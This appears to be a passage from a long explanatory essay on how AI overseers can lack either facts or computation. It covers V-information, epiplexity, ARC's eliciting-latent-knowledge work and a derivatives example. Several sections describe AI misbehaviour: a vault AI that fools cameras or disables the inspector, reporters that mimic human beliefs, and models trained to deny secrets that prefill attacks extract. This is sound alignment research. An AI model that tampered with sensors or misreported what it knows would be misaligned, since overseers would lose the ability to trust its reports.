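The reason is that an unlimited predictor that has X can apply t itself. A limited family may contain a good predictor for t(X) but no predictor that first applies t to X. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A program that can read ordinary language gets almost no information from the encrypted text but a great deal from the decrypted text.

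V-information also suggests a way to measure both gaps in bits:

H_V(Y | X) = H(Y | X) + [H_V(Y | X) − H(Y | X)]

The first term on the right is the size of the information gap. The bracketed term is the size of the computation gap. It can't be negative, and it shrinks as the family of predictors grows. In theory, this gives a sharp line for any fixed overseer, but the overseer can usually estimate only the total. Xu and colleagues prove that a sample of cases is enough to estimate V-information when the family isn't too complex. Shannon information, however, is hard to estimate for complicated data. With the pseudorandom bits, an overseer would measure a loss of one bit per bit of output and have no efficient way to find out how much of it came from each gap.

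Finzi and colleagues also object that V limits a predictor's running time but not the time needed to find it. The two-line program that prints the factors of RSA-896 therefore causes the same problem here as it did for the definition of a computation gap.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that charges for the length of the program as well. They call it *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, and it comes from an old idea about compression. To send data to someone else, a sender can first send a program P that gives every possible data set a probability, and then use those probabilities to encode the actual data. The cost in bits is the length of the program, |P|, plus its average surprise at the data. Let P\* be the program with the lowest total cost among all those that run within a time limit T:

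P\* = the P that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The cost of P\* then has two parts:

- S_T(X) = |P\*| is the epiplexity, the structure that an observer with this time limit can learn.
- H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)] is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that remains unpredictable to it.

A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity. A million coin tosses have a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the program only has to give every string the same probability. The million pseudorandom bits get practically the same scores as the coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom output has time-bounded entropy close to the maximum for any polynomial time limit and epiplexity close to a small constant. The generator has turned 256 random bits into nearly a million bits that look random, while creating hardly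 any structure.

Every bit of an answer stored in a program adds to |P|, but this guards against stored answers only if the data varies. Suppose X is one particular output of the generator. A program containing the right 256-bit seed reproduces all million bits quickly, so by the definition they contain no randomness and only a few hundred bits of structure, plus the length of the generator. This is true even for an observer who has no hope of finding the seed. Aaronson's proposal about knowledge had the same weakness, since it worked for families of questions but not for single ones.

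Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. Counting a network's weights would greatly overstate its length as a program, so they encode the training process that produced the weights. The rough version of the method takes the loss on each training example, subtracts the final loss, and adds up the differences. If a network's losses on five successive examples are 8, 5, 4, 3 and a final 3 bits, the estimate is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 bits. Random data and trivial data both get low scores, because the loss never falls on the first and falls almost at once on the second.

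A more rigorous version trains a second network on text that the first one generates and adds up the bits needed to correct the second network's predictions. It usually takes two to ten times as long as the rough method. The rough estimates tend to be several times higher, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method gives the low-compute, batch-by-batch signal that a developer would need to train a model for epiplexity directly.

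### Three apparent paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues use the measure to explain three statements that hold in classical information theory but seem wrong in practice. One is that deterministic processing can't create information. They tested it on cellular automata, rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbors. A rule needs only eight bits, one for each combination of three cell values. The team trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps and estimated the two quantities for 100 million tokens of results.

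Rule 15 makes a simple repeating pattern, which the networks soon predicted almost perfectly, so both measures were low. With rule 30 the loss hardly moved, so the data had high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the data had high epiplexity and moderate time-bounded entropy. The three rules have the same length and running time, so the length of the generating program doesn't predict how much an observer can learn from its output.

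Classical theory also implies that order doesn't matter, since the entropy of X plus that of Y given X equals the entropy of Y plus that of X given Y. For a limited observer, order can matter a lot, as it does with two primes and their product. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version for one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that only reorder their inputs. The time-bounded entropy is larger in the hard order, by an amount that exceeds any fixed multiple of log n once n is large enough.

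They looked for the same effect in chess, training networks of up to 160 million parameters on five billion tokens of games. In one version, the moves came before the final position, so the network could get the position by following the moves. In the other, the position came first, and the network had to work out how the players might have reached it. The second version had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, but the difference disappeared at small compute budgets.

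The team then trained a network from each version on 50,000 examples of new tasks. The two did about equally well at chess puzzles, but the one originally trained with positions first was much better at judging which side was ahead. This is some evidence that the extra structure is useful, although Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

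The remaining paradox is that a model trained to match its data can learn more than the process that generated the data, even though that process is already a perfect match. For example, a crime novelist can choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues. In a more formal version, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 random cells, hid up to five of the starting cells, and trained networks to predict the result from the rest. The networks had to account for the possible values of the hidden bits, while the generating program only had to run the rule and delete some bits.

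With h hidden bits, the loss fell to h bits, and the computation needed to reach that point grew exponentially with h. The experiment's loss curve shows both gaps, since the loss above h bits was a computation gap that more computation closed, and the remaining h bits were an information gap that no further training could close.

Another experiment hid information that the networks could infer from the data. A random process generated sequences from eight symbols, using a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The networks saw some rows of the table, then a sequence of 512 symbols from the process. They learned to use the visible rows and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence. Networks that saw only some rows needed both methods, so epiplexity was higher than when they saw the whole table or none of it.

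More computation can also reduce the structure that an observer has to learn. When Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps, networks that predicted the final row directly had to learn shortcuts, probably by recognizing the patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Epiplexity rose with the compute budget up to a threshold. Above that threshold, networks that wrote out every fourth row on the way to the final one did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly because repeating the rule takes only a short program. The team expects such drops to be uncommon for natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

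### Structure in ordinary data

Finzi and colleagues measured epiplexity, the structure an observer with limited computation can learn, in web text, chess games and small images. They used five billion tokens of each and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. In all three, structure was a tiny part of the total information, and over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel.

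For larger amounts of data, the estimates come from published scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. When the computation budget is well below the point where data becomes the limit, a typical law implies that increasing computation tenfold raises epiplexity by about 55% and reduces the excess loss (the loss above the law's fixed minimum) by about 15%.

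Under their formula for language, an observer with unlimited computation could learn at most about 11 gigabytes of structure from a trillion tokens, which also contain about 330 gigabytes of unpredictable detail. Doubling the text would raise the limit on structure by roughly 64%. So even in this model, where the computation budget matters a great deal, an observer eventually needs more data to learn more.

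These figures are rough because they rely on the less rigorous way of estimating epiplexity and assume that the scaling laws hold far beyond the experiments. The theory guarantees much less. Finzi and colleagues prove only that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length.

The fixed minimum in a scaling law isn't evidence of an information gap, either. For example, web text contains hashes, short codes that a program computes from a file, and no realistic language model could predict them even if the text also contained the file. Finzi and colleagues accept that, with far more computation, a much shorter program might account for natural data, perhaps by simulating the laws of physics.

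### Stored answers

One way to save computation is to do it once and keep the results. A chess endgame table lists every position with few enough pieces and records whether perfect play leads to a win, a loss or a draw. Programmers build it backwards, marking the checkmates first, then the positions from which a player can move to one of these, then the positions in which every move loses, and so on until nothing more changes. The only input is the rules of chess, so the table's entropy given those rules is zero.

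A player, though, uses the table as a store of facts, looking up a position as a traveler looks up a town in an atlas. If the table or the atlas is missing, the obvious remedy is to get another copy. The main difference is that a player who doubts an entry can recalculate it from the rules, given enough time, while a traveler who doubts the atlas can't calculate where a town is.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, stores its results less exactly. It started with the rules of chess, which take up a few hundred bytes, and a short training program, and it used no human games. But the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. By Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing, since the rules and the training method determine nearly everything in it. Finzi and colleagues argue that computation produced the structure in the network. An observer with unlimited computing power wouldn't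 need that structure, because it could find the best move with a short program that searches every line of play.

Physicists make a similar exchange when they simulate particle collisions. According to *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), the simulation turns structure that is only implicit in the theory into a form that a limited learner can use. Sometimes giving the learner the program is enough. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, notes that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse once the learner also has the simulator's code. The experiment with rule 54 suggests that the learner must also have enough compute to run the code. Below the threshold, the networks did better with learned shortcuts than by applying the rule repeatedly.

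Noguer i Alonso also distinguishes limits on computation from limits on attention. In economists' models of "rational inattention", an agent can't take in everything, so it has to choose what to look at, but it draws every conclusion that follows from what it sees. The overseer with ten million unread pages of company records on its own disk mainly has this problem. Once somebody points to the right page, the answer takes a minute to read. An overseer with an encrypted message may have read every character without being able to decrypt it, and nobody can help by pointing to the part that matters. The definition of a computation gap covers both overseers, but they need different kinds of help.

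### Data in place of computation

Extra samples can reduce computing time even when none of them contains the answer. Suppose each sample has 1,000 measurements, and an observer wants to know whether some group of ten varies together while the rest are random noise of equal size. With few samples, the observer may have to test every possible group of ten, about 2.6 × 10²³ in all. With many more samples, it can examine the measurements one at a time, because each member of the group varies slightly more than the rest.

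Statisticians call this problem sparse PCA detection. According to Finzi and colleagues, Berthet and Rigollet showed in 2013 that any polynomial-time method needs more samples than the minimum an observer with unlimited time needs, assuming that certain other problems are hard in typical cases. An overseer with only that minimum therefore has enough evidence but too little computing power, and it can make up for this by collecting more evidence of the same kind.

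More data can't always make up for a shortage of memory. For example, a hidden rule might depend on whether the sum of certain bits in a 1,000-bit string is odd or even. Slightly more than 1,000 random examples usually determine the rule, and a computer with about a million bits of memory can store them all and find the rule quickly by solving equations. Ran Raz proved that if memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of bits in each example, a learner needs exponentially many examples. The extra data would still help in principle, but no one could collect that much.

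Quantum physics provides a larger contrast between learning and computing. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, consider a quantum circuit that takes p numbers as its input and produces a measurement whose average value is f(x). Suppose an ordinary computer could calculate f efficiently from the description of any such circuit. It could then efficiently solve every problem that a quantum computer can, which most theorists doubt. But for one fixed circuit, however complicated, f is only a quadratic function:

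f(x) = Σ Bₖₗ xₖ xₗ

The function has p² coefficients, where p is the number of input numbers, and a learner can fit them from measured examples without simulating the circuit. Huang and colleagues prove that with N examples the average error is at most a constant times √(p²/N). For ten input numbers and an error of 0.1, that means about 10,000 examples, multiplied by a constant that depends on the details.

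The results differ partly because they address different questions. The hardness result is about all circuits, whereas the learner has examples from only one. The hardness proof works even when p is 1, where f is a single number for each circuit. A learner who has seen that number has nothing more to learn about that circuit, but is no better prepared for the next one. The examples are stored answers from a device that has already done the computation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their example needs about as much data as there are coefficients, and they then study methods that can work with much less.

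The paper also constructs a case in which one example is enough. It starts with a yes-or-no question about strings, which any computer can answer easily, and a bit h(n) for each string length n, which no efficient classical program can compute. If h(n) is 1, the answers for strings of length n stay the same, and if h(n) is 0, they are all reversed. Without data, no efficient classical program can answer the new question. With a single labeled example of length n, a program can work out h(n) and then answer the question for every other string of that length.

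For an overseer, h(n) is one missing bit. The bit might come from a quantum computation the overseer can't run, which creates a computation gap, or from a coin someone tossed in another room, which creates an information gap. One labeled example closes the gap in either case.

Computer scientists treat such examples as a limited form of *advice*, extra input that depends only on the length of the question. Huang and colleagues point out that if nature worked like an ordinary computer, examples from it could never add this kind of power, because a program could efficiently generate the same examples itself. But nature is quantum-mechanical, so measurements can contain the results of computations that ordinary computers cannot do efficiently. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using quantum computers to produce such data for ordinary ones. Laboratories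 already do something similar when they measure a property of a material that known equations determine but nobody can calculate.

*Exponential quantum advantages in learning quantum observables from classical data* (2024) proves that for some physically realistic tasks, a quantum computer can learn from measured data while a classical learner given the same data fails. The proof assumes that classical circuits of polynomial size can't simulate the hardest processes that quantum computers can run.

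### Where the exchange stops

Data can in principle replace any computation with a short answer, because someone who has done the computation can send the overseer the result. The overseer must then trust the result or find a way to check it. More computation can make up for a missing fact only if the overseer's evidence depends in some way on that fact.

Xu and colleagues prove this limit for V-information. If X and Y are independent, I_V(X → Y) is zero for every family of predictors, even the family of all possible ones. Their definition requires that any probabilities a predictor can give after seeing x are also available to the observer without x. If x has no connection with the answer, a forecast based on x does no better on average than the best of those fixed forecasts, so more computation doesn't help the observer learn from x.

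We can see the limit in the opening example by adding one more bit to the million, from a new coin toss that the generator never used. An observer with unlimited computing power that has seen the first 300 bits can predict the other 999,700 generated bits, but has only a 50% chance of guessing the extra one. An observer with ordinary computing power has practically a 50% chance on each of them, and can't use any efficient test of the string to tell which bit came from the coin. If this second observer is then given the seed, it can predict the whole million, but the extra bit is as uncertain as before.

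## Knowledge that a model draws from data its overseer could also obtain

Much of the text that developers use to train language models is publicly available. Suppose a training set contains 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that these models process, and a token averages three quarters of a word. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about 375,000 years to finish it. An overseer could instead hire 375,000 people for one year, which would cost $15 billion at $20 an hour. Each person would read only about 30 million words, so they would still have to combine what they learned. A training run processes the same text in weeks or months.

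The model may therefore end up with knowledge that its overseer lacks, even though both had access to the same data. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report such knowledge. Researchers still use the report's terms.

### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system is built around a *predictor*, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault could carry out. A search program runs many sequences through the predictor and picks the one whose forecast would look best to a human. Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but anyone can watch the forecast video and see whether the diamond is in it.

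But some sequences make the video look good without protecting the diamond. One might let a thief swap in a fake, and another might leave a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, because otherwise it couldn't forecast the video after the camera stops showing the room.

They have no formal definition of knowledge. Roughly, they look for a feature of the predictor's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and improves the forecasts by doing so. This is a weaker requirement than the cryptographers' definition, under which a party knows a secret only if an extractor can get it out. Nobody yet has an extractor for the vault example, and the problem is to find one.

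Christiano and colleagues recommend adding more cameras but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might defeat every sensor, including a human inspector. In the worst case they imagine, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

### Two reporters with the same training score

A more direct approach is to attach a *reporter* to the predictor. This component would read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard ones.

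To see what such training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayesian networks. The nodes of such a network stand for facts, like the voltage on a wire or the presence of a robber, and the arrows show which facts depend on which. Given the values of some nodes, the network yields probabilities for the rest. Two quite different reporters could then come out of training:

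- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's nodes into the human's. The predictor might have a node for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single node for where the diamond is. The translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, then sets the human's node to "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the forecast video, and works out what a human who saw them would believe.

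If a thief takes the diamond in plain view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the thief first puts a picture in front of the lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is there. The training set contains no cases like this, because the people who label it would get them wrong. The two reporters therefore get the same score in training, unless some labels are mistaken, which favors the human simulator because it reproduces the mistakes.

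In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems. Suppose an evaluator rewards the answers it thinks most likely, is always right during training, and is wrong in at least one situation outside it. Then any training method that doesn't favor one equally capable system over another may produce a system that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, the method is certain to produce such a system. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels. The labels don't determine whether the model will predict real bugs or the bugs that the engineer would notice.

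For a perfect evaluator, the theorem only rules out certainty. It doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and it doesn't cover methods that favor one capable system over another because of how each computes its answers.

### Inaccessible information

Christiano had described a wider class of such facts in 2020. He called information *accessible* if an overseer can reach it in either of two ways. The first is direct checking, where the overseer can test a claim at least once during training, using other accessible information if necessary. The second is transfer, where the simplest model that answers the checkable questions also answers the question at hand correctly. He called all other information *inaccessible*.

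For example, an overseer can check a forecast of what Alice will say tomorrow by waiting a day. Training on such forecasts might transfer to forecasts for next year, if the simplest model that works for one day also works for longer periods. But the overseer can't check a claim about what Alice is thinking. A model may well represent her thoughts, because doing so helps it predict her words, but it would need extra machinery to describe them, and training on her words doesn't supply that machinery.

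This distinction is separate from the one between missing facts and missing computation. The factors of RSA-896 were accessible even before anyone could find them, because they are easy to check. But no amount of computing time gives the overseer a way to check a claim about Alice's thoughts.

*Iterated amplification*, a training method Christiano had proposed earlier, makes more information accessible. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving these to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to match their joint answers, and repeat the process with the new assistant. Each round lets the overseer draw on more work than one person could do, while the smallest pieces stay simple enough for a human to judge.

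Christiano doubted that the method would reach everything, because some knowledge can't be broken into pieces that a person can check. A programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain, but be able to justify this only by saying that such intuitions, built up over years, have usually been right. A large model could have many features of this kind, tested only by trial and error during training. He thought this would be a hard case for every known approach, and said it hadn't made him more pessimistic about amplification in particular.

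In the comments, one reader pointed out that transfer is of little use to an overseer who can't tell whether it has worked, since a model trained on checkable questions might answer uncheckable ones with whatever sounds most believable. Christiano replied that he meant transfer that makes the answers real evidence, which he conceded is hard to define formally. This objection is an early version of the problem of the two reporters, which Christiano's definition doesn't solve. Another reader thought that any method of unlocking inaccessible information would probably either reduce performance or create a new way to attack the system.

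### Why science might cost more than training

If the human simulator is a problem because people misread the video, an obvious response is to help them read it better. Christiano and colleagues develop this idea in several stages.

First, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them, while an observer checks three others and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer would give the wrong answer and be penalized. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 would match every label, and would still fail when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

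People could then learn the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for everything people do to improve their understanding, from reading books to running experiments. They suppose that AI assistants could automate most of it and grant, for the sake of argument, that amplification, debate (in which AI systems argue before a human judge) or a similar method makes these assistants honest.

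Christiano and colleagues object that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's numbers in small steps that each reduce the error on the data, and nobody has to understand any of the steps. Science changes people's beliefs through arguments and experiments that they can follow. There is no particular reason to expect both to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a hypothetical, more powerful version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The model that can explain this could easily take much more computation to train. Biology might then advance mainly through networks that make excellent predictions but that nobody understands.

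This matters because they want a *competitive* solution, one that adds only slightly to the computation needed to train the system. If honest reporting multiplied the cost of training, some developers would probably do without it. Suppose training a predictor costs $1 billion and training its reporter costs another $100 million. Doubling the cost of the reporter would raise the total by only 9%. A predictor that had to reason entirely in human concepts might cost many times more, or predict less accurately.

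This case clearly fits the definition of a computation gap. The overseer and the predictor have the same data. The overseer also has a procedure, science, that might extract the same knowledge from it, but the procedure requires more resources than the budget allows.

The claim about the relative resources required is only a plausibility argument, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could still show that organized human inquiry can learn anything that gradient descent can, with similar resources. It is also unclear whether limited resources are the only obstacle. When a reader asked whether AI-assisted science would solve the problem if computation were unlimited, the reply was a guess that it still wouldn't, at least not without a lot more work.

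### Imitative generalization

If gradient descent is the cheaper way to learn, people could perhaps use it to improve their own understanding. *Imitative generalization*, another of Christiano's proposals, searches for background knowledge z that would help people to predict the data. It chooses the z that maximizes

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the training examples. Prior(z) is how plausible people find z before seeing the data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to the correct answer y for the case x if they took z as true. Because people need to consider only one example at a time, the data set can be far too large for anyone to read. Afterwards, people use the best z to judge new cases, and a model learns to imitate their judgments.

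A common illustration uses photographs of dogs in which every husky happens to stand on snow. An ordinary network might learn that a husky is any dog with white pixels beneath it, which fits the photographs just as well as the rule that a husky is a large dog resembling a wolf. If people consider the wolf rule a thousand times more plausible, it scores about 10 bits higher (log₂ 1000 ≈ 10). The method therefore selects the wolf rule, and people who use that rule will recognize a husky on grass.

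For the vault, z would have to contain everything that gradient descent could learn from the recordings. That might be far more text than a person could read, so people would need AI assistants to consult it for them. Alternatively, z might be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. Searching for such a z could be much harder than training an ordinary model, which would bring back the problem of limited computation.

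Christiano and colleagues set those difficulties aside and raise another, *ontology mismatch*. They had hoped the search would add new physics to the human's network and leave familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber" in place. But the network that predicts best may have no such nodes. It might represent the room as atoms, or forecast politics without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messier cases, in which the model's internal quantities correspond to nothing people have words for. Someone who adopted such a network would predict the video very well but be unable to say where the diamond is.

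They compare the situation to one in which aliens who simulate our universe give us the simulation's code and a program that displays the simulation as video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code themselves, but with the code in hand, they might match its parts to everyday objects within a few years. The right match might be obvious once they saw it. That would be encouraging, because understanding a finished model could take much less work than discovering it. But a training method needs an explicit rule for recognizing the right match, and nobody has one. Without such a rule, a search for the match may find another human simulator.

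### Charging the reporter for its computation

No training label separates the two reporters, so Christiano and colleagues also look for differences in how the reporters compute their answers. The human simulator has to work through the human's whole network to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. Penalizing computation time in training might therefore select the direct translator.

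The translator's advantage can disappear as the predictor grows. Suppose that simulating the human takes a billion steps per question, and that the translator has to look at a tenth of the predictor's nodes. If the predictor has a million nodes, the translator needs only 100,000 steps, far fewer than the human simulator. If it has 10¹³ nodes, the translator needs 10¹² steps, a thousand times as many as the human simulator.

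The translator compares more favorably if the computation needed to simulate a human also grows. Reasoning from evidence to causes can be exponentially hard, so a simulator that has to get difficult cases right may need more and more time, while the translator can reuse the predictor's work. This helps only if the training set contains questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the predictor. An encrypted message wouldn't help, because it would be hard for both. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to build such a training set, but they can't rule it out, and they found this idea more hopeful than any of those above. They would even accept a reporter that wasn't always honest, provided it had learned to translate to save time, because developers might then be able to extract the translation from it.

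One refinement penalizes the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it must wait for. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, whereas the human simulator must wait until the predictor has computed what the camera will show. But a careful thief might disable the camera first and decide later whether to steal. What the human will believe is then settled before it is settled whether the diamond is stolen, so the penalty favors the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

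The overseer could also check the reporter's answers against one another. If two scenes are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating a human. Christiano and colleagues liken these checks to interactive proofs in which a verifier questions two provers that can't communicate. Such a verifier can check far more than it could with one prover, because neither prover knows what the other was asked. Keeping a false story consistent might take more computation than translating. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that some consistent false story always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth.

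In these proposals, the two reporters have the same evidence and labels, so the overseer hopes to tell them apart by what each has to compute. Whether that works depends on the size of the predictor and the difficulty of the questions, and nobody has shown that the direct translator will still need less computation than the other reporter as systems grow.

### Three ways to lack the answer about the diamond

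An overseer may not know whether the diamond is safe for several reasons. One is an information gap, which another sensor could fix. For example, the thief might toss a coin in a corridor without cameras and steal the diamond only if it lands heads. If nothing that the vault does or records depends on the result, neither the overseer nor the predictor can work out what happened, and even a perfect direct translator could report only a probability. Friedl and colleagues give the historical example of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and when Johann Galle first observed the planet through a telescope in 1846, he corrected the calculated position by one degree.

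More often, the predictor's advantage comes from recordings that it trained on. For example, anyone who studied a million hours of video from similar vaults would learn that a certain flicker appears only when someone has covered the lens. As with the company records, the overseer is missing computation if it already has the video, and information if it would have to buy it. The predictor has learned the same thing in both cases, so its latent knowledge fits neither category until someone specifies what data the overseer has.

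Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its operator camera images and readings from a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with a laser. The operator receives every reading but can't interpret them, so the AI is much better at judging the shapes of objects. Friedl and colleagues attribute this advantage to the AI's better model of the world. In a footnote, they mention that extra computing power could have the same effect, but exclude it by assuming that all agents make the best use of the models they have. The assumption simplifies the theorems, but it doesn't address where the better model came from. The AI could have learned it from data the operator never had, or from more computation on data they both had.

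Finally, the overseer might have the recordings, the trained predictor and plenty of computing time. It could repeat the training run and get a second predictor much like the first, but it still wouldn't know which internal quantities represent the diamond.

This could be just another computation gap. The overseer has the predictor, the data and its own use of the word "diamond", and if these determine the right translation, it lacks only the computation to find it. Unlike with factoring, however, nobody knows how to test a proposed translation, because a human simulator may pass every check the overseer can think of. With more computation, the overseer could generate more candidate translations, but it still wouldn't know which one to believe.

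In some cases, neither definition applies. Both assume that the question has a definite answer X, and a difference in concepts can leave it without one. Christiano and colleagues contrast a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake with one who replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years. In the second case, whether the vault still contains "the diamond" depends on what the overseer means by the word, and neither more observation nor more computation will settle that.

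Christiano and colleagues exclude such cases by considering only questions with unambiguous answers. In the comments on ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra explained that people may be unable to understand how the diamond was stolen, as long as they can understand that it is gone. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, objected that what counts as "the same diamond" always depends partly on how people model the world, so a system that searches hard enough for unusual situations may find ones where the human concept no longer clearly applies. ARC's side conceded that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but argued that the existing proposals already fail in cases that everyone would call clear.

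Friedl and colleagues also avoid the difficulty by assuming that the AI and its developers share the same set of variables. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in the answerer's own model of the world. Untranslated knowledge seems to be a separate kind of gap only in that case, because someone has to decide what the question means before anyone can look for the answer. If the question is simply whether a thief has taken the diamond, the gap is computational, but the overseer cannot check the result.

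### Research in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the problem has a solution that works even in the worst case. Nobody has found one. Friedl and colleagues state the problem formally but don't solve it.

Researchers have made more progress on an easier problem, in which a model conceals something they already know. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports on three families of models trained to use a particular fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective were *prefill attacks*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Techniques that examine a model's internal state also helped consistently, but less.

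These results show that a model's denial can be easy to get past. They are little help with the vault case, because the researchers planted each secret themselves and could state it in a few words, so they could always check the auditor's guess. Anthropic made a related distinction in 2026 when choosing problems for AI systems to research automatically. It noted that deception and some other failures have public benchmarks, and listed eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise, where human judges could miss an automated researcher's errors.

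*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get around the weakness of human labels. During training, developers vary the quality of the oversight and tell the model how good it is. In use, they ask the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, hoping it will extrapolate beyond the evaluators it was trained with. A reader of the 2021 report had suggested a similar method that used a series of increasingly strong evaluators. The reply was that a reporter might learn to imitate the best evaluator people could ever provide, who would still lack whatever only the predictor had learned. The same could happen here, since no training example shows what an ideal evaluator would know that the best human evaluator doesn't.

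*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the training data instead. The system would store most sources in the form "someone claimed x", and reserve the plain form "x" for measurements, proofs and hypotheses about the world. An overseer could then use the plain form to ask where the diamond is, and ask separately what people would say.

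The plan also separates data from computation unusually clearly. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and dataset. More computation brings the system closer to this target, but it can't reveal a hazard that the data gives no evidence of. Bengio and colleagues set out what the conversion of sources must achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it. They also say that the wider pattern of evidence, not the wording alone, must determine what a plain statement means. The plan therefore relies on the link between the system's internal variables and human words that Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to verify.

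ARC has moved toward explaining how networks compute. Its recent work includes mechanistic estimation, its term for calculating a quantity such as a network's average output from the network's structure, instead of the usual approach of running the network on many random inputs. ARC now has fairly general methods that can compete with such sampling on some families of mathematical problems. Christiano has returned as executive director, and in *returning to arc* he describes the aim, which he calls an ambitious bet, as finding mechanistic explanations of what networks do and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

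## Holding a complete description without being able to read it

An overseer who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, has a complete description of the model's computation. The weights, the input and a record of any random choices together determine every intermediate quantity, so each has zero entropy given that information. An overseer who still can't tell what the model is computing faces a computation gap. The weights leave other questions open, such as whether the model's picture of the world is true. Research on financial markets suggests that an overseer with a computation gap may not be much better off than one who lacks facts.

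### Contracts with nothing withheld

Financial derivatives are contracts whose payments depend on other assets, such as mortgages. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) examines whether a seller can cheat its buyers even when it publishes exactly what each contract contains.

Economists usually attribute this kind of cheating to a missing fact. A shorter version with the same title uses the example of a used car worth $1,000 if it works and nothing if it is a "lemon". If one car in five is a lemon and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $800. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which leaves only lemons on the market.

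Banks can avoid this problem by pooling loans. Suppose each of 100 mortgages has a 10% chance of defaulting and otherwise pays $1 million. A contract that pays out the first $80 million they produce has less than one chance in a thousand of falling short, so its buyer has little reason to worry about which mortgages are bad.

Arora and colleagues model a bank with loans in N groups, sorted by things like region and credit score. Loans in good groups default half the time, and loans in bad groups always default. Everyone knows that up to 2n groups are bad, but only the bank knows which. It packs the loans into M products, each containing D loans from D different groups. A product pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default.

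For example, suppose there are 90,000 groups, up to 1,000 of them bad, and 10,000 products of 10,000 loans each. A product with no bad loans should have about 5,000 defaults, give or take 50, and we can assume it stops paying if more than 5,200 of its loans default. If the bank mixes the loans at random, each product gets about 110 bad ones, which raises the expected number of defaults to about 5,055, so nearly every product still pays. But the bank could instead put 700 bad loans into each of a few selected products. Those products would average 5,350 defaults and almost certainly fail, while the others would have slightly fewer bad loans than average.

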